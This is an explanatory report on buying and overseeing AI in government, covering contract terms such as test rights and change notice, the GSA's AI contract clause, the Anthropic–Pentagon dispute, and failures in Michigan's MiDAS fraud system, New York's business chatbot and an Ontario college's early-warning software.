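A low price is little help if the contract prevents the buyer from finding out that the product has got worse. Seven kinds of contract term most affect whether the buyer can find this out.

| Term | What the buyer gets | Why sellers resist |
|---|---|---|
| Test rights | Permission, and a technical route, to run its own cases through the live product | Tests use computing power and may produce embarrassing results |
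| Notice of model changes | Time to test a new version while the old one still works | Running two versions costs money, and another company may control the dates |
| Incident reports | Early news of errors and security breaches | Reports can lead to claims and worry other customers |
| Limits on use of data | Confidential files and test cases that stay out of training | Customers' data helps to improve the product |
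| Liability | Compensation, and a seller with a reason to prevent failures | One failure could cost more than the whole contract earns |
| Export of data | Records that another product can read | Customers can leave more easily |
| Termination | The right to stop using the product and stop paying | The seller may lose income it was counting on |

Some of these terms depend on each other. If a seller can train its model on what a welfare office types in, the office's test cases may end up in the training data and no longer be a fair test. A right to terminate is less useful if the office cannot export its records. Advance notice of a new model is no use to a buyer without test cases ready, as Zava observes, because the notice period will run out while staff are still writing them.

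Sellers have good reasons for some of their resistance, since many build on models they neither control nor fully understand. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement represents companies that sell commercial products to the federal government. Its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that contractors can be responsible only for what they control, and that many can't force a model's maker to disclose the intermediate steps behind an answer. This argument is a weaker reason to refuse test rights, because the seller controls its own finished product and can let the buyer run cases through it.

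### The GSA's clause

The GSA spent most of 2026 trying to put such terms into a standard contract clause, numbered 552.239-7001. The first draft, published in March as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given federal agencies most of what the table lists.

Agencies could have run their own benchmarks at any time on the version of a system that government users saw. The contractor would have had to provide tools for running the tests automatically. The government would have owned the tests and methods and could have kept them secret, so the contractor could not have prepared its product for them. Before replacing a model, the contractor would have had to make a reasonable effort to offer the new one alongside the old for at least 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. It would also have had to report security incidents within 72 hours, and it could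 not have used government data to train models. Agencies could have exported everything in open formats.

Other parts of the draft had less to do with evaluation. It allowed only AI systems developed and produced in the United States. It gave the government a licence to use a system for "any lawful Government purpose", and barred the system from refusing a request because of its maker's discretionary policies. It also required sellers to make commercial efforts to follow two "unbiased AI principles" from an executive order by President Trump. The first was that a system should be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and the second was that it should be neutral and nonpartisan, without favouring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion".

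An agency can test truthfulness on questions with known answers, but neutrality is much harder to test because people disagree about which answers are neutral. Under the draft, if an agency ended a contract because the contractor broke the principles, the contractor would have had to pay the reasonable costs of removing the system. Those costs could have been large, even though there was no agreed way to measure neutrality.

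The GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. It dropped the sweeping licence, protected trade secrets from the duty to provide documents, and required the government to give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed a move to risk-based screening of foreign-owned suppliers but still wanted narrower rules on who owns data and a phased start.

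Companies objected mainly to the way the June draft spread responsibility along the supply chain. The duties reached developers and other firms that might have no contract with the government, as Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, explain. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, describes the responses of three large companies:

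- Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's model does. It asked the GSA to withdraw the rule, and said the agency had no authority to make one for the whole government.
- Nvidia argued that publishers of open models could not meet the duties because they may never deal with the government or see its data. The rule would therefore have shut their models out of government contracts.
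- Microsoft shared the concern about open and third-party models. With Nvidia, Palantir and more than 230 other companies, it had signed a letter in July in defence of open-weight models, which argued among other things that they help users to avoid lock-in.

Nvidia's point seems right, since someone who publishes a free model and never sees a government file has no data to safeguard. Palantir's argument is a problem for buyers, though, because an agency that buys through a platform usually has no contract with the model's maker. If the platform isn't responsible for how the model behaves, the agency has nobody to hold to account when the model fails. The platform at least chose the model and can test it before offering it to customers.

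### The version now in force

In late September the GSA issued the final version of its AI contract clause as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, before it took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) and *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, describe the changes.

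| Issue | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Efforts to follow the "unbiased AI principles" | Principles kept | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity; documents about the principles on request |
| Who has duties | Contractor answers for every company supplying the AI | Duties also pass to firms by role, such as developer or operator | Duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data |
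| Suspension | Until the seller fixes the problem | Until the seller fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, with no limit | Capped | At most 25% of the affected order |

On a $2 million order, the contractor would now owe at most $500,000 towards removing the system. The cap lets sellers estimate their risk, but an agency that has built its work around a product could easily spend more than that replacing it.

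All three versions of the clause include the right to test. The government can still run its own benchmarks on the system its employees use, and the contractor must make its best efforts to provide the means to do so. The clause also overrides a seller's standard online terms where the two conflict, which matters because employees often accept such terms with a click and nobody at the agency may have read them.

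The duties to give notice are weaker than they look. The 30-day and 15-day trials of a new model remain, but contractors need only make reasonable efforts to provide them. If another company is retiring the model, the contractor must tell the agency within five business days and offer the replacement as soon as it can. When a change makes a system less accurate or weakens its safeguards, the contractor has seven days from noticing it to report it, so an agency may use a worse model for weeks before anybody tells it. Zava advises buyers to ask when the trial period starts, and to run a test through the promised route during the pilot, when they can still withdraw.

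Tillipman said "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles", according to Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final text a significant improvement, but thought an official could still use its wording on objectivity to put political pressure on a seller. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but worried about the government's right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", because the phrase could mean almost anything.

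In late November the clause was still a deviation, with formal rulemaking and another round of public comments to come. The GSA had planned to add it to its main schedule of pre-negotiated contracts on 6 November. The clause covers only purchases in which a large language model is a material feature, so it would not normally apply to a hospital's sepsis alarm or a court's recidivism score. It also gives agencies a right to test but does not require them to do so.

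OpenAI's October agreement includes the GSA's AI terms and is open to state and local governments. A small city that orders through it may get testing rights it could not have negotiated alone.

### Other standard terms

The White House's Office of Management and Budget gives federal agencies general instructions on AI in two memoranda from April 2025, both still current. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires an impact assessment for high-impact systems, while M-25-22 covers how they buy it. M-25-22 tells agencies to seek terms that prevent lock-in, such as portable data and clear pricing, and to stop sellers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. It also calls for contracts that let agencies monitor a system's performance. A third memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, explains how to apply the "unbiased AI principles" to purchases of language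 models.

These memoranda instruct agencies and do not bind sellers until an agency writes the terms into a contract. Bradley (2026), a law firm that advises contractors, expects the GSA's clause to indicate the direction of federal purchasing, because M-25-22 directs every agency to adopt similar requirements. M-25-22 excludes common commercial products that merely contain some AI, such as a word processor, but the GSA's clause expressly covers document and productivity tools with a built-in language model. Offices often acquire AI through such tools without anyone choosing it.

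The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, follow the AI Act closely. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for the rest. The high-risk version makes the seller responsible for risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and lets the public body audit whether the seller complies. Use is voluntary, and public bodies can adopt the clauses before the Act's postponed duties begin. But the clauses leave price, liability and intellectual property to the main contract, so a town that attached them to a seller's standard agreement could have strong audit rights and little right to compensation.

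In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, which created the AI FactSheet, also publishes a vendor agreement with AI terms that local governments can adapt. It is probably the most useful of these documents for a city with one overworked lawyer. The seller must be willing to sign it, though, and a town buying 50 subscriptions has much less bargaining power than the federal government. None of these terms covers small purchases that employees make under the seller's own terms.

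M-25-22 sets out what an agency should aim for, and the GSA's clause has the most precise terms on testing and replacing a language model. The European clauses give more detail on how a high-risk system should be built and documented. A school district could borrow from all of them, but it would have to write its own terms on the renewal price, which the standard texts mostly leave to the parties.

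### When buyer and seller disagree about use

Contracts can also break down over how the buyer may use a product. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.

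Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following events from a later court opinion. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented a significant risk to the department's supply chain, and on 6 March the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days.

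The department held that it should be able to use a model it had bought for any lawful purpose. A military that relies on software has an obvious interest in knowing that the seller's policies won't block a lawful operation, and elected governments, not companies, normally decide how armed forces act. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. A seller can reasonably decline work it considers dangerous, and the department was free to buy from someone else. Anthropic argued that the department went much further than that by labelling the company a security risk, and that the label was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority.

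The courts have split, partly because the department relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in Northern California found one of the designations to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other, two to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk covered by the law. Anthropic said it was considering further review, and the judges delayed the effect of their decision (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). The legal dispute was still going on in late October, according to Wilkinson.

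The dispute also affected organisations that had taken no part in it. The surviving designation restricts defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, however well it performed in their own tests. CCIA, a technology trade association, criticises the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain. Civilian agencies also faced uncertainty. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* reports that the government had told all of them to stop using Anthropic's products. By October, however, the health department was arranging to keep Claude and the GSA had negotiated a new discount.

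The GSA's first draft clause, which appeared soon after the dispute began, would have settled the same question in the government's favour for every purchase it covered. The June revision dropped the broad licence. Other buyers can avoid a smaller version of the problem by listing their intended uses in the contract and having the seller confirm that its policies allow them. A police force, for example, should find out before it signs whether the model will refuse to summarise descriptions of violent crimes.

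### When the seller collapses

The Los Angeles school district lost a chatbot because the company behind it ran out of money. In March 2024 the district launched Ed, an assistant that was supposed to help pupils and parents with tasks ranging from homework to checking bus times. A start-up called AllHere built it under a contract worth up to $6 million, of which the district had paid about half. In June AllHere put most of its staff on unpaid leave, and the district switched the chatbot off, though the website around it stayed up. AllHere later entered bankruptcy, and in November federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors, partly by exaggerating the company's revenue and customers.

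The usual exit terms depend on the seller still existing and having staff. A bankrupt company may be unable to export records, help with a move or pay compensation, and the buyer has to wait with the other creditors for any money it is owed. The buyer may also struggle to trace its data. A former AllHere engineer told the news site The 74 that the company had broken the district's privacy rules in handling pupils' information. Once most of the staff had gone, the district had few people left to ask where that information was.

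Deletion terms work only if the buyer can check that the seller has complied. The GSA's clause requires contractors to delete government data, any models adapted with it, and all copies and backups at the end of a contract, and to document the deletion. Zava suggests agreeing the form of that record before signing, since it might otherwise list only the uploaded files. A buyer can also have data deleted at regular intervals during the contract, which leaves less behind if the seller fails.

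Some buyers of ordinary software use escrow, under which an independent party holds a copy of the code and releases it if the seller collapses. Escrow would have helped Los Angeles only in part, because to keep Ed running the district would also have needed engineers who understood the code, its own agreement with the supplier of any outside model, and money for computing. It could have prepared more cheaply by checking AllHere's accounts and customers before signing, paying in stages for completed work, and keeping up-to-date copies of its records on its own computers.

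## Checking and correcting the system in use

A system that did well in the buyer's tests can fail a year later. Different people may apply, the seller may replace the model, and staff may stop reading the outputs carefully. To notice such failures, the buyer has to keep a record of each case: what went in, which version of the system handled it, what came out, what staff decided and what happened afterwards. It should also keep the original material. Whisper, an OpenAI tool that doctors use to transcribe consultations, often invents whole passages when nobody is speaking, according to a news investigation cited by the AI Now Institute. Without the recording, nobody can later tell which passages were invented.

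### When the cases or the model change

*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) studies a public college in Ontario that uses software to predict, as students arrive, who will fail to finish their programme. International enrolment at the province's public colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and in 2024 the Canadian government capped student visas. A model trained on data from the years of growth is now used to make predictions about a different intake.

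A change in the mix of students can mislead the college by shifting the overall share flagged, even if the software stays the same and no student becomes more likely to fail. The researchers' version of the system flags 24% of domestic students and 8% of international students. International students make up 42% of the records, so it flags about 18% of everyone. If their share fell to 20%, the overall figure would rise to 21%. The college should therefore track the rate for each group separately.

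Accuracy takes longer to check, because the college won't know for years who finished. In the meantime, it can watch for signs of trouble, such as more blank fields, a different age range or a sudden shift in the scores.

The contract may entitle the buyer to notice of model updates, but the buyer still has to find out what changed. It can keep a fixed set of past cases with agreed answers and run them through the system every month and after every update. It should compare the results case by case, because the total score can stay the same when individual answers change. If the old and new versions each get 180 of 200 cases right, the new one may still fail on 12 that the old one handled, and those 12 may all come from one kind of applicant. A language model can also answer the same question differently on different days, so the buyer should first run the set several times on one version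 to learn how many answers change without an update.

### Michigan's false fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to determine, with no human check, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. It flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later re-examined 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, as Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports. Even if the other 31,000 or so findings were all correct, 39% of the total were wrong. At that rate, a random check of 100 findings would almost certainly have turned up at least 25 mistakes.

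Michigan's state auditor found in February 2016 that only 8% of appeals had ended with the fraud finding upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). A high success rate on appeal is a strong reason to re-examine some of the decisions that nobody appealed. It doesn't prove that most decisions are wrong, because people who appeal probably have better cases than people who don't.

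A small number of appeals is not reassuring either. The auditor also found that in 2014 the agency had failed to give accused people proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. If an office wrongly accuses 1,000 people, of whom 50 appeal and 46 win, its managers see few appeals even though the office has corrected fewer than 5% of its mistakes.

Officials have never fully explained what went wrong. Government Technology reports that the problem was probably in converting data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe. The agency would neither confirm nor deny this. Records show that officials should have known about the problem more than a year before they stopped letting MiDAS run without human checks. Meanwhile, the state charged quadruple penalties, garnished wages and seized tax refunds.

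Stopping the automatic findings did not help the people already accused. By May 2017 the agency had paid back only $722,093, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency said it owed a refund in 13% of the reversed cases, partly because it had often not collected the penalty. After a full review, its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, put the refunds at more than $20.8 million. A buyer needs to be able to list everyone a faulty version affected, or it will have to reopen cases one by one, as Michigan did.

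The agency kept MiDAS, with staff confirming each fraud finding, but the system had not been programmed for some of the claims filed during the pandemic. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that on claims under the CARES Act, the federal relief law, MiDAS could decide fraud only on certain questions, such as whether someone was available for work. It could not decide fraud when a claimant had submitted false documents about eligibility for pandemic aid.

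An audit estimated that the agency had paid $10.2 billion to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible, Bridge Michigan reports. The software was only partly responsible, because the eligibility rules also changed several times and the agency faced a surge in claims. But an agency that checked only for false accusations, the error that had embarrassed it before, would have missed payments to ineligible people. In December 2023 the agency said it would replace the system.

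### New York's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It ran on Microsoft's cloud platform, and the city relied heavily on outside contractors for the wider project. Journalists, not the city, exposed the chatbot's mistakes. In early 2024 The Markup and THE CITY found that it told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. According to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information*, it also told a shop owner that a cashless store was legal, although such stores had been illegal in the city since 2020.

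Days later, *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024) reported that the city had left the chatbot online. Officials added a warning not to treat its answers as legal advice, corrected some answers and seem to have narrowed the questions it would take. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024), a partner at Nuvalence, a firm that worked on the tool, had earlier praised the city's small-business department for always asking "How do we get to yes?" In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general government services.

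By then the city was collecting ratings and producing weekly reports, but it interpreted them generously. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) examined the figures for July and August 2025, when users asked more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors put dissatisfaction at 71%, consistent with dividing the 50 negative ratings by the 70 rated answers. The technology office put negative feedback at around 2.25%, consistent with dividing the same 50 by the total number of questions.

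The office's percentage counts everyone who said nothing as satisfied. The auditors' percentage has a weakness too, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither percentage measures how often the answers were wrong, because a business owner who believes a wrong answer may well give it a thumbs up. The city would have learned more by having someone who knows the rules check a random sample of 200 answers.

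The office also claimed accuracy of more than 95%. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts recorded instead of the number of questions asked. Dividing by questions would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August. The office had also left out answers that its own staff had marked "Room for Improvement".

The auditors then tried the chatbot themselves. When asked about business rubbish, it first replied that it had no information, then answered the identical question in detail. It failed on "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but worked once the auditors corrected the grammar. This kind of fault does the most harm to people whose first language isn't English, and they may not realise that other wording would have worked. The city's own report for August had recorded no inconsistent answers.

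The technology office rejected the auditors' recommendations and said it already tested the chatbot for flaws. It supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test as evidence.

A month later the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the news reports and proposed shutting it down to save money, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, almost two years after the first reports.

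A new law requires the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is to assess agencies' tools and set up a process for complaints and corrections. The office was due by June, with $1.4 million for six employees, but there was no sign of it in July, according to City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### Faults of the product and faults of the agency

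Who caused a failure matters because a buyer can ask the seller to repair a faulty product, but will repeat its own mistakes with the next one. In New York, the wrong and inconsistent answers were faults of the product. The city was responsible for leaving it online, extending it to new subjects and choosing measures that made it look good. A better model would have made fewer errors, but the city would have been just as slow to find the ones that remained.

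Responsibility is harder to divide in the Michigan case. If the trouble did lie in moving old records into MiDAS, the fault could have been in the software, the agency's data or the work of combining them. The agency was plainly responsible for the rest. It let the system accuse people without a human check, gave them poor notice and collected penalties while the problem remained unfixed. With proper notices and a caseworker reading each file, the same software might have produced a backlog of bad leads instead of at least 20,000 false accusations.

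### The people a system never flags

Both failures eventually came to light because somebody received a wrong accusation or a wrong answer. When an early warning system overlooks a student, the student receives nothing that would reveal the mistake. McConvey and colleagues describe an invented but typical case of an international student who is struggling in his third language. The software predicts that he will succeed because most past international students did, so he isn't on any adviser's list. The college finds out that he was struggling when he doesn't register for the next term.

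McConvey and colleagues used 168,550 student records from the Ontario college to ask whether a buyer could correct such errors without access to the model. They could not experiment on the seller's system, so they built a replica and did not let themselves inspect or retrain it. Because they only simulated a buyer's restrictions and used data from one college, the exact rates may not apply to the college's real software, let alone to other products.

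They tried six published methods of making the results fairer, mostly by adjusting the model's scores. One of them sets a separate threshold for each group so that the system flags equal shares. The researchers chose a target of half. The table gives approximate results per 1,000 students in each group, worked out from the rates in the paper. "Wrongly flagged" students would have finished without help, and "missed" students did not finish and were never flagged. (The paper counts predicted success as the positive result, so its "false positives" are the missed students.)

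| Per 1,000 students | Flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, before | 244 | 52 | 150 |
| Domestic, after | 530 | 244 | 56 |
| International, before | 84 | 16 | 87 |
| International, after | 564 | 422 | 13 |

The system now flags the two groups at almost equal rates, 53% and 56%, up from 24% and 8%. It also misses far fewer students who need help. But the researchers think advisers can handle only about 8% to 25% of students, based on the replica's own flag rates and earlier fieldwork at the college. If advisers saw 250 of the 530 flagged domestic students, chosen at random, they would reach about 135 who needed help. Before the correction, they reached 192 by seeing 244. Advisers could start with the students at highest risk, but that would largely undo the equal rates.

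Some of this damage comes from the target, not the method. If the researchers had aimed to flag 18% of each group, the advisers could still have handled the total. The college would then have had to defend moving places from domestic to international students, when about 34% of domestic students did not finish, compared with about 16% of international students.

Two of the other methods widened the gap between the groups. Both treated the smaller group, international students, as disadvantaged and gave it more favourable predictions. A favourable prediction here means the student is expected to succeed, so these methods took international students off the advisers' list. One method removed 706 of them, and the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56% to 77%.

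Another method made the rates at which the system wrongly flagged men and women nearly equal by flagging hardly anyone. The share of struggling students it missed rose from 56% to 84% among women and from 41% to 73% among men. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases like this, where the figures on the college's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The remaining methods mostly changed little.

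No method could do much for the smallest group, the 154 students whose gender the college recorded as unknown. Only 42 of them were in the test data, too few to adjust a threshold with any confidence.

The college can look for missed students directly. Suppose advisers phoned 200 international students, chosen at random from those the system had not flagged. By the rates in the table, about 19 of them would be heading for failure. The calls would help those 19 and give the college an estimate of how many others it was missing. The college could repeat this each year with another 200 calls.

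Wrongly flagged students are harder to count once the system is in use. If an adviser helps a flagged student and she graduates, she will look like a false alarm in the records, although the flag may be the reason she stayed. The Ontario college had run support programmes for years, but the researchers could not remove this effect because they had no records of which students received help. A college that records every meeting can compare students just above the threshold, who got a call, with similar students just below it, who did not.

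### When staff stop checking

Many buyers rely on a person to catch the system's mistakes, so they should measure how often that happens. If a benefits system is wrong in 10% of cases and staff change 2% of its decisions, at least four in five errors get through. A high rate of changes can mean that the system is poor or that staff never trusted it. To find out which, managers can have a second person decide a sample of cases without seeing the system's output. They can also test whether staff catch mistakes by adding a few cases with deliberate errors and withdrawing them before they affect anyone.

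The clearest recent evidence of staff checking less comes from programmers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. These rose from 21 a month per active developer to 44 by April 2026.

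The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of changes. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. Some of the code approved without comment may have been fine, but there is no way to tell which from the study.

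The pattern is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI and typically a smaller share of AI-written changes, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests a few very active people account for it.

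### Activity and results in software companies

The company that He and colleagues studied met its target, but the target was a count of changes, which measures activity rather than quality. To check quality, the researchers measured the share of changes that developers later reversed, and it did not rise. They warn that this measure misses defects nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limit on spending. Its bill for one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month in nine months.

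It is unclear how much of the increase AI caused. Developers started using the tools at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had started with colleagues whose use stayed the same that month. The comparison suggests that using the tools led developers to make about 1.5 times as many changes. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time, and AI may or may not explain it.

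The gains from AI tools shrink at each step from writing code to getting people to use it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers saved 180% more batches of changes, worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. App marketplaces gained new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

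Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and neither can easily replace the other. A simplified version of one stage, with equal weights, is:

output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *A* is the incoming code, *H* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it, and both start at 1. If *H* stays the same, doubling *A* raises output by 21%, and no increase in *A* can raise it by more than 26%. A welfare office whose software drafts decisions twice as fast could run into the same limit if every draft still needs a caseworker's full attention. The office could also raise its output by having caseworkers read less, which would look like a success if it were judged by the number of completed cases.

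The GitHub study leaves out most software that companies write for internal use, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. Even so, these companies and researchers had measurements that many public buyers lack. They knew what each developer produced before adopting AI, and they could see within weeks whether someone had reversed a change or released a product. Mistakes in software are also easier to correct than the wrongful detention of a defendant, who can't recover the months lost, because reversing a change usually takes only some time.

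A welfare office can copy part of this. It can introduce a system one branch at a time and use the later branches as a comparison. It can also have experienced staff re-decide a random sample of closed cases, including refusals that nobody appealed. It will still struggle to trace people who gave up before applying. A court can count how often judges correct a drafting tool's citations, but when it detains someone, it still can't find out whether the risk score was right.
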